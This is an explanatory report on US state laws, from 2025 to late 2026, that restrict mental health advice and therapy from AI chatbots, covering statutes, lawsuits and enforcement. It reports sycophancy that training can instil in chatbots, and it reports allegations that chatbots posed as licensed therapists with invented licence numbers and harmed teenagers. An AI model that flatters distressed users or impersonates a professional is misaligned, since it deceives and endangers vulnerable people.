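# US State Laws Restricting Mental Health Advice from AI Chatbots

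## How states came to regulate chatbots and mental health

Since 2025, US states have passed laws on what AI chatbots may say or offer to people who bring them mental health problems. *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, a January 2026 article by Shalina Chatlani for States Newsroom's Stateline service, reported that states were passing laws to stop chatbots such as ChatGPT from offering mental health advice to young users. It attributed the laws to a trend of people harming themselves after seeking therapy from the programs.

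None of the four state laws that Chatlani cited is specifically about young users. The Illinois and Nevada laws are therapy bans, which forbid offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Both cover clients of any age and allow some uses of AI, although Chatlani wrote that the two states "completely banned" it for behavioural health. According to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey that quotes the statutes, an Illinois therapist may use AI on recorded sessions if the client consents in writing, and Nevada's restriction on clinicians covers direct care. Both laws bind those who offer or give therapy and do not penalise a person who asks a chatbot for help.

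Utah and New York allowed the chatbots under conditions. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to tell users that it is not human. New York requires the same of a companion chatbot, which must also respond to signs of self-harm. A California law introduced special rules for minors later in 2025, and other states followed in 2026. A ban that covers adults needs a different justification from a condition on a product or a rule for children.

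### The chatbots and the therapist

Legislators have written laws for three kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, converses on any subject. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, offers its user an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship, though each statute has its own definition. A mental health chatbot is one its maker offers for therapy, counselling or emotional support.

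People also use general-purpose chatbots for company. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for Virginia's legislature, examined this overlap in August 2026. In JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, concluded that separating companion chatbots from other chatbots people use for company has little policy value. She cited Pew Research Center surveys in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59%, while 9% used the companion app Character.AI. Among adults, 14% used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. However, Allmann found signs of greater risk in products sold as companions.

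All three kinds now usually run on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Prediction alone does not make a model helpful in conversation, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. Because people tend to like being agreed with, the training rewards agreement along with accuracy and usefulness, and the model learns to affirm its user's views even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it can arise without any developer intending it.

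Sycophancy may produce a worse essay, but it is more serious for someone in despair, because part of a therapist's job is to question firmly held beliefs that are making a client worse. Mitch Prinstein, a senior science adviser at the American Psychological Association, told States Newsroom that constant agreement gives children "a false sense of intimacy and trust". The same warmth may also help some users. JCOTS noted that some people find a chatbot less judgmental than a person and reflect more freely with it, but also that models trained towards sycophancy make more errors.

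States license human therapists. They set the training and examinations required to practise, and licensing boards hear complaints and can suspend or withdraw a licence. Clients can also sue for malpractice, and the court then compares what the therapist did with what a competent colleague would have done. Chatbots have no such licence, and although their makers can be sued over a defective product or a deceptive advertisement, this usually happens after the harm, and there is no settled professional standard for judging what the chatbot wrote. Pennsylvania has still tried to apply its licensing system to a chatbot. In May 2026, as JCOTS recorded, the state's Board of Medicine sued Character.AI over a chatbot named "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

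### Three deaths and the response to them

Much of the pressure for new laws came from bereaved parents. Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she began talking to characters on Character.AI in 2023. She died by suicide that November. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, described what happened in NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Police found conversations on Juliana's phone in which chatbots introduced sexual content uninvited, and she at first asked them to stop. She later told another character about severe mental health problems, which Montoya believes came largely from shame over the earlier conversations.

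Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, her complaint alleged that Character.AI had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, that the relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote of harming himself. According to court documents, he was exchanging messages with the chatbot shortly before he died. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had also been struggling with his mental health. This makes it harder to isolate what the chatbot contributed.

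Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. He had confided for months in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. His family is suing its maker, OpenAI, and claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for his death.

The reports leave little doubt that all three young people had long and intimate exchanges with chatbots. The claims that the companies were at fault, and that the three would have lived without the chatbots, remain allegations. By these accounts, none of the three was using a product sold as therapy. Two used a companion service and one used a general-purpose chatbot, so a law aimed only at mental health chatbots might not have applied to their cases.

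Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Garcia said her son had spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots" designed to seem human and to keep children engaged. Raine said that his family was convinced Adam's death was avoidable, and that thousands of other teenagers could be in similar danger. States Newsroom reported both statements. Both parents had lawsuits under way, and a Senate hearing does not test such claims as a trial would.

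The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in the same month. On 11 September it sent orders to Alphabet, which owns Google, and to Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It asked how the companies evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, how they limit children's use of the chatbots and the harm to children, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that these orders let the agency conduct a broad study without pursuing a particular enforcement action. The orders are not a finding that any of the seven companies broke the law.

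Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case. They also settled four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, including the Montoyas'. The companies disclosed no terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST. A week later Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement praising the company's recent safety measures and promising to keep working together. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreements are weak evidence on whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm. They also ended some of the earliest chances for a court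 to examine that question in full.

By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them about children and some about adults. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 at 36, sued Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line. If such claims hold up, a law that covers only minors would leave out some of the people harmed.

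States have also begun to sue under consumer protection statutes that long predate chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads people to believe it has clinical expertise. In October, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, filed their own suits, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and exposes vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it has protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Character.AI entered bankruptcy that month and put itself up for sale in a court-supervised process. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares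 Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

### The laws from 2025 to December 2026

State legislators have mostly said they are acting because there is no federal law. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate who was preparing a bill, told States Newsroom that Congress had been slow and that states "had no choice but to fill in that gap". In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to override state AI laws and establish a national framework. The order exempted child safety protections, and JCOTS reported that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. This suggests that child-specific rules increased in 2026 partly because of legal tactics, as well as evidence about children.

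Companion chatbots drew the most legislation in 2026. By 1 September, twelve states had passed laws on them, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve laws include a disclosure rule, which requires that users be told they are talking to an AI, and require a crisis protocol for the chatbot to follow when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The protocol usually refers the user to a crisis line such as 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

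In the autumn California and New York went further. California's law requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and to submit to an independent audit. New York's law bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with anyone under 18, including flattery and claims to be a real person with emotions. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, described the New York law as part of a move from requiring disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating chatbots' design, but said that several of its categories were broad or undefined.

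| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | New York passes the first companion chatbot law as part of its budget; California follows with SB 243 | JCOTS |
| 7 May 2025 | Utah's law on mental health chatbots takes effect | Moen |
| 1 July 2025 | Nevada's therapy ban takes effect | Moen |
| 1 August 2025 | Illinois's therapy ban takes effect | Moen |
| August 2025 | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies and demand safeguards for children | JCOTS |
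| September 2025 | The FTC opens its inquiry; parents testify in the Senate | Lennett; States Newsroom |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | Nolan |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs the executive order on state AI laws | States Newsroom |
| 7 January 2026 | A court filing shows the Character.AI settlement | Duffy |
| May and June 2026 | Pennsylvania sues Character.AI; Florida sues OpenAI | JCOTS |
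| June 2026 | Rhode Island and Vermont pass therapy bans | Moen |
| 1 July 2026 | Tennessee's law against advertising AI as a mental health professional takes effect | Moen |
| September 2026 | California's governor signs the law on risk assessments and audits | ABC News |
| October 2026 | Character.AI enters bankruptcy; eight states sue OpenAI | Harrison Dupré; Levy |
| 28 October 2026 | New York's governor signs the law on unsafe features for minors | ABC News |
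| December 2026 | Still to take effect: New York's new law, on 1 January 2027, and companion chatbot laws in nine other states, during 2027 | ABC News; Tobey and colleagues |

Published totals of bills and laws differ considerably, mainly because their compilers count different things. John Shumate, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and his colleagues searched all the states for legislation between January 2022 and May 2025. They found 143 bills with a direct or indirect connection to AI and mental health, and 20 laws in 11 states that addressed the subject meaningfully and explicitly. They sorted the legislation into professional oversight, harm prevention, patient autonomy and data governance, so it covered much more than chatbots. Their search also ended before the Nevada and Illinois bans took effect. Their 20 laws are therefore largely different from those in the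 table.

Counts that cover only chatbot bills start later and rise quickly. JCOTS found about 100 such bills in 34 states in 2026, and found that 16 states had enacted chatbot laws that year by the end of July. It also gives 16 as the number of bills enacted, which seems inconsistent because Rhode Island legislators passed both a therapy ban and a companion chatbot law. By November, Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot-specific bills in 37 states. Most of these bills have not become law.

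Tobey and colleagues probably have the fullest list of laws in place. Besides the twelve companion chatbot laws, they named eight states with laws solely about mental health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Rhode Island is on both lists, which makes 20 laws in 19 states at the start of September. The autumn laws in California and New York bring the total to at least 22 laws in the same 19 states. Moen counted only 18 laws in 16 states on 25 October, before New York's governor signed that state's second law. Moen left out any law whose text was not available from an official source, and Moen's list of mental health laws does not include Delaware or Maine.

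These laws fall into three groups, though a single statute may combine features of more than one. Therapy bans, as in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont, reserve therapy for licensed professionals. Conditional laws, such as Utah's and New York's first law, permit the chatbots but require disclosure and, for companion chatbots, a crisis protocol. Child-protection laws, such as New York's second law, restrict what a chatbot may do with users under 18. Supporters and critics disagree about whether chatbots contribute to suicide or mostly attract people already at risk, and about whether they help people who have no therapist. They also disagree about whether the legal definitions cover the chatbots people actually use, whether the restrictions violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, and whether Congress should replace the state laws with a federal one.

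## The case for reserving therapy to licensed people

States license therapists because bad therapy can injure people, and clients in distress often have trouble telling good therapy from bad. Supporters of therapy bans apply the same reasoning to chatbots, which have no training or duty of care and no licence that a state could revoke. Supporters argue that a company allowed to offer therapy through a chatbot can sell something the state would stop an unlicensed person from selling. An opinion article in Maine's Sun Journal said that licensing exists to ensure that only trained and qualified people practise, and that chatbots lack the perspective a person brings to therapy.

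The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation made this case in a 2025 press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., said residents deserved care from "real, qualified professionals" and not from computer programs whose answers harm patients. The department worked on the law with legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), whose director of legislative affairs, Kyle Hillman, called it "a win for both public protection and professional integrity". The department also said the law would protect providers' jobs, which could draw accusations of protectionism. According to NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, the association's Nevada chapter led the campaign for that state's law because AI products were offering "therapy" without credentials or oversight.

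The supporters' evidence is stronger on deception than on the quality of treatment. In the summer of 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and with the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia. The complaint, as summarised in the federation's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of enabling chatbot characters that posed as licensed therapists. The characters allegedly gave users invented licence numbers and falsely told them that their conversations were confidential. These allegations come from an advocacy group, but regulators can easily check a licence number, and Pennsylvania's later suit over the "Emilie" chatbot concerned similar conduct.

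On treatment, the Illinois department cited a news report in which a therapist chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. This single example shows that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, but not how often this happens or how chatbots compare with human therapists. The department also cited experts at a 2024 hearing of two Illinois House committees. They warned regulators against seeing AI as a cheaper alternative to expert medical care, which was a view about policy rather than a finding about outcomes.

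If the problem is that chatbots are passed off as therapists, a state can forbid that and still allow honestly labelled products. A full ban is justified only if therapy from a chatbot is too dangerous or too unaccountable even when users know they are using a chatbot.

Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, testified that making therapeutic decisions, interacting with clients and recommending treatment all depend on a professional's training and ethical judgement, the Sun Journal reported. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), Representative Tina Spears, a sponsor of that state's law, said that talking to a chatbot feels to many users like talking to a friend or a therapist, although chatbots do not meet a therapist's professional standards. If she is right about how it feels, a label may not be enough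 to stop people relying on a chatbot as they would on a therapist. Beth Bixby, who runs Tides Family Services and supports the Rhode Island law, wrote in the same document that it was essential to keep AI out of therapeutic communication with young people in juvenile justice and child welfare, where outcomes depend on trust and clinical judgement. All three relied on professional or political judgement, and none cited a comparison between clients who used chatbots and clients who saw therapists.

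### The Illinois act, clause by clause

The Illinois *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) passed both chambers unanimously and became Public Act 104-0054 on 1 August 2025. The act is short, and legislators elsewhere have copied much of its wording.

The central clause, in section 20, bars any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The clause mentions internet-based AI only as one way of offering therapy, so it applies to unlicensed people as well as software companies. The act defines therapy broadly, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Its list of licensed professionals includes clinical psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists, psychiatric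 nurses in advanced practice and some addiction counsellors.

The same section restricts the professionals themselves. A licensed professional may not let AI:

- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations, unless the professional reviews and approves them;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The act allows AI to produce treatment plans and recommendations if a professional approves them, but its other bans have no such exception. The ban on therapeutic communication is strict because the term covers any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. The act's examples include offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress. A therapist therefore could not give clients a chatbot to comfort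 them between sessions, even if the therapist read every exchange afterwards. The act also seems to forbid software that infers a client's mood from voice or facial expression, even if the software only alerts the therapist.

Section 15 of the act still lets professionals use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about the logistics of therapy. They may also use it for supplementary support, which includes keeping records and therapy notes, finding referrals for a client and analysing anonymised data to track progress, if a professional reviews the analysis. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces and for its use of data. The act contradicts itself by defining administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication" and then giving the drafting of communications as an example. Legislators in Rhode Island and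 Colorado avoided this by writing "therapeutic communication" instead.

Before using AI for supplementary support in a recorded or transcribed session, a professional must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and must get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. As written, the requirement does not apply to a therapist who uses AI to compile a list of referrals or to tidy notes from a session that nobody recorded.

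The last category in the definition of a licensed professional is any other professional the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, and the four prohibitions and the consent rule bind only licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist seems free to use AI in ways that a psychologist cannot. Aldhalimi (2026) points out in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that the two may be treating the same patient, and that hospitals and clinics will have to decide how to apply different rules to their staff.

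Read literally, the exclusion would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy in Illinois, because the act's central clause allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy offered to the public. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would probably read the act together with the state's separate licensing of doctors. But a company that hoped to sell AI therapy under a psychiatrist's supervision could not rely on the exclusion with much confidence.

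Section 35 exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material. The definitions limit religious counselling to clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support to people with their own experience of mental illness or of recovery from addiction. A chatbot can therefore qualify only for the exemption for self-help and educational material, which applies if the material is available to the public and does not claim to offer therapy. Representative Bob Morgan, the House sponsor, said that residents would keep access to relaxation and calming apps.

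Illinois's law has no exemption for research, or for software that the federal Food and Drug Administration has authorised as a medical device. Aldhalimi objects that the law therefore treats a vetted device as no safer than an unvetted one. HB 5003, a later Illinois bill, would add a limited exemption for clinical research.

The licensing department enforces the act. It may investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The violator has 60 days to pay. The act does not create a private right of action, so an injured client seeking compensation would have to sue under another law.

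### Nevada's AB 406

Nevada's governor signed AB 406 on 5 June 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Illinois act became law two months later. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has separate rules for AI providers, public schools and clinicians.

AI providers, meaning anyone who operates or supplies an AI system, may not state or imply that a system can give professional mental health care, or that any part of it, including an avatar, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. They may not knowingly program the system to make such claims. They also may not make available a system that is "specifically programmed" to give a service that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a person gave it.

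Whether a service is legal in Illinois depends mainly on who conducts it, while in Nevada it depends on what the provider claims about a system and built it to do. Nevada's rule is stricter in one respect, because it makes no exception for a therapy chatbot that a licensed therapist supervises. It exempts only tools for a clinician's administrative work and self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The word "specifically" makes the rule less strict in another respect, because the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it programmed the system to converse on any subject and not to give therapy.

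Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. School staff may still use it for administrative tasks, and they may use it while counselling pupils if they follow a policy that the state's Department of Education must write. The policy must include a way to examine how accurate and effective the AI is, which none of the other therapy laws discussed here requires.

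Nevada bars clinicians outside schools from using AI in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for scheduling, billing, records, session notes and analyzing operational data, but they must check the accuracy of any records and notes it produces. The law covers people in training and explicitly includes psychiatrists, so it doesn't have Illinois's gap for physicians. It has no equivalent of Illinois's consent rule, though clinicians must comply with privacy law.

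A provider that breaks the rules, or a person who poses as a therapist without a credential, faces a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health may investigate and sue to collect the penalty. Clinicians who break the rules that apply to them commit unprofessional conduct, and their licensing boards can discipline them. The division must also publish advice on finding licensed care, getting free or low-cost help in a crisis, and best practices for using AI when seeking mental health care, which may include when to turn to a professional. Legislators evidently expected people to keep consulting chatbots after the law took effect.

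### The five laws of 2026

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats Illinois's central clause almost word for word. It took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Its rules for clinicians are looser than Illinois's. If the client consents, a therapist with an established relationship may let AI communicate with the client therapeutically. The therapist remains responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight but not for the vendor's algorithms or outputs. The act also omits Illinois's ban on detecting emotions and exempts approved research and FDA-cleared tools. Therapists may discuss, and give guidance on, AI software that clients say they already use on their own initiative.

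Rhode Island's law is weak on penalties, which apply only to breaches of confidentiality. The Executive Office of Health and Human Services may investigate other violations and write regulations, but the act sets no fine for a company that offers AI therapy. Orrick's *Rhode Island*, a law firm's summary, suggests an injunction or the revocation of a licence as likely sanctions. Of these, only an injunction could apply to a software company, because it has no therapist's licence to revoke.

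Vermont's Act 156, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), lists death by suicide among the harms it is meant to prevent. It bars corporations and other entities from offering mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved research study. Its definition of a professional is far wider than Illinois's and includes physicians, peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists on a state roster. Vermont therefore reserves therapy for human professionals but does not require all of them to be licensed.

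Another definition in the Vermont act, that of mental health services, may matter more to companies. It covers services that diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or care. A company could argue that a chatbot that talks with users but never makes such a determination is not providing mental health services. But the act expressly counts clinical reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication, and its stated purpose is to stop AI from delivering care independently. A court would have to decide whether a service must involve both therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions to meet the definition.

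Professionals in Vermont may use AI tools that comply with the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, as long as they review and approve any services. They may also prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised software. A company that violates the act also violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, under which the attorney general and private parties can sue. *Side by Side Summary* (McLinn, 2026), a comparison of the bill's drafts for legislators, lists a civil penalty of $10,000 per violation. The state's AI advisory council must report on professionals' use of AI by 15 January 2027, with recommendations for further legislation.

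Maine's governor signed LD 2082 on 13 April 2026. The official record, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the legislature amended the bill before passing it. The original version, the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082*, barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional provided it. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the enacted prohibition in the same terms. Orrick says the law exempts approved research and interventions that federal health agencies have authorised.

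As introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have banned anyone from offering psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The signed act, *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), has no such clause. It forbids anyone to claim, in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs, that the system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed professional. It also forbids telling users that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. The legislature's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), classes these claims as unfair or deceptive trade practices.

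Most of the Colorado act concerns therapists. A therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist takes part in real time. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. A therapist needs written consent to use AI to record or transcribe a session, and may not turn away a client who refuses. The act also covers anyone else lawfully permitted to provide psychotherapy, with no exception for physicians.

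Tennessee's law, which the Tennessee Department of Health lists as Public Chapter 647, is less than a page long. The governor signed it on 1 April (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). It bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing to the public that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. The law also includes a private right of action (LexBlog, 2026), which could make violations costly.

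| State | What the law forbids | Who must comply | Penalty | Enforcer | Effective date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions | Individuals and companies; licensed professionals | No stated fine for offering AI therapy; penalties for breaches of confidentiality | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates | 22 June |
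| Vermont | Offering mental health services, including through AI, unless a professional provides them | Companies and other entities; professionals must review and approve AI-assisted services | $10,000 per violation; discipline for professionals | Attorney general and private plaintiffs; professional regulators | 17 June |
| Maine | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it; uses of AI by professionals beyond permitted support | Any person; licensed professionals | Remedies under the Unfair Trade Practices Act; discipline for professionals | Enforcers of the Unfair Trade Practices Act; licensing boards | 14 or 29 July (sources differ) |
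| Colorado | Claiming that AI provides psychotherapy, equals a licensed professional or offers similar confidentiality; AI therapy without a therapist taking part in real time | Any person, for claims; therapists, for use in treatment | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act; discipline for therapists | Enforcers of the Consumer Protection Act; licensing boards | 12 August |
| Tennessee | Advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Liability in private lawsuits | Private plaintiffs | 1 July |

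Orrick gives July 14 as the date Maine's law took effect, while Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives July 29. The law is now in force whichever date is correct.

### How many states ban AI therapy

News reports often give the number of bans as seven. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), a November article for Becker's Hospital Review, lists Illinois, Nevada and all five states in the table. The Becker's Behavioral Health article lists the same seven, which it took from a mid-year report by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. That article describes Colorado's law as one that "prohibits AI therapy chatbots".

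Under the statutes of five states (Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine), a company breaks the law by offering AI therapy without a professional, or in Nevada by offering a system built to provide it, even if the company describes the product honestly.

Tennessee's law restricts only what developers and deployers tell the public. A company can offer a chatbot for emotional support if it does not present the chatbot as a mental health professional or as able to act as one.

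Colorado is a closer case, because its act stops a therapist from handing a client over to a chatbot. But a company that employs no therapists only has to follow the rule on claims. The act exempts wellness tools from that rule if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A product that treated a disorder would lose the exemption and have to follow the rule on claims, but the act would not ban it. The bill as introduced contained a ban, but the final act does not.

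The total of seven would also be wrong if laws against false claims counted as bans. Nebraska's LB 525 prohibits a conversational AI service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. This rule is much like Tennessee's, yet Nebraska is not among the seven. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) also lists Idaho as having enacted a law on therapy chatbots by April, and Idaho is not among the seven either.

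AI therapy may also be unlawful in some of the 45 states that have not banned it. Many of them have older laws against practising a health profession without a licence, and Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI tests whether such a law can apply to a chatbot. If that suit succeeds, other states could take action against AI therapists without passing a ban.

### New York's pending bill

New York may add a sixth ban. Its first law on companion chatbots does not reserve therapy for professionals, but a separate bill would. Senator Gonzalez introduced S 8484, the New York State Senate's *Oversight of Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2025), on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the Illinois act became law. Assembly Member Simon introduced A 9106, the New York State Assembly's *Oversight of Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2025), in September.

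The Assembly text closely follows the Illinois law, with the same central clause, four prohibitions for clinicians and rule on consent for recorded sessions. It also leaves physicians out of the definition of a licensed professional, so New York would also treat psychologists and psychiatrists differently. The main change is the maximum fine, which is $50,000 per violation, five times as high as in Illinois. The state's commissioner of education, who oversees the licensing of mental health professionals, would impose fines after a complaint and a hearing.

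Both versions went to their chambers' higher education committees on 7 January 2026. That is the latest action listed for the Senate bill in LegiList's *S 8484* and for the Assembly bill on BillTrack50. New York's 2025–2026 session ends this month, so unless both chambers act before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal in 2027.

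## The case for allowing mental health chatbots under rules

People already confide in chatbots. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults in which 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice, and 65% of those users did so monthly. Supporters of conditional laws conclude that states should require chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, protect what users tell them, and refer anyone in danger to human help. Aldhalimi calls this a consumer protection approach because it treats the chatbot as a product and holds the companies that make and supply it responsible. If a state restricts only clinicians, a patient can still leave a session and turn to an unregulated chatbot.

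The Washington State Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of its companion chatbot law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), that these chatbots "may offer benefits, such as accessible emotional support and engagement". It also found significant risks, including emotional dependency and the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts, and considered these greater for minors.

In Oregon, a coalition of suicide prevention and mental health advocates promoted a similar bill, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law* (2026). People can support both such a law and a therapy ban, and Rhode Island has both. The two approaches conflict only over honestly labelled chatbots offered for treatment. Utah permits these, while Illinois forbids them unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

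### Utah's HB 452

HB 452, sponsored by Representative Jefferson Moss, took effect on 7 May 2025. Most of its rules are in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a new chapter of the state code.

A product must meet two tests to count as a mental health chatbot. It must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Its supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person must believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. Because a reasonable person's belief is enough to meet the second test, a disclaimer in the terms of use may not exempt a product. The definition excludes software that only plays scripted material, such as guided meditations, or only analyses what people write in order to match them with a human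 therapist.

The chatbot must disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is an AI and not a human:

- before a user can reach its features;
- at the start of any interaction, if the user has been away for more than seven days;
- whenever a user asks whether AI is involved.

A daily user may therefore see the notice only once unless they ask. Another 2025 Utah bill, SB 226, requires up-front disclosure in "high risk" interactions, which include medical and mental health care. Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored it to narrow an earlier law that covered all AI chatbots and that he had come to think was too broad, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025).

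Besides requiring disclosure, HB 452 bars a supplier from selling or sharing a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user tells the chatbot. The supplier may pass health information to a healthcare provider who requests it with the user's consent, or to the user's health plan at the user's request. It may also share health information with a contractor if the chatbot needs this to work, but both companies must then follow the federal health privacy rules as if they were a hospital and its contractor. Read literally, these exceptions cover only identifiable health information, not the rest of what a user types. This could be a problem for a supplier whose chatbot runs on another company's model, because the supplier has to send that company the whole conversation.

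A chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. The supplier may not use what a user has said to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. For example, a supplier could not show advertisements for sleeping pills to users because they mentioned insomnia. The only exception is that a supplier may use conversations to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still recommend therapy, including a particular licensed therapist.

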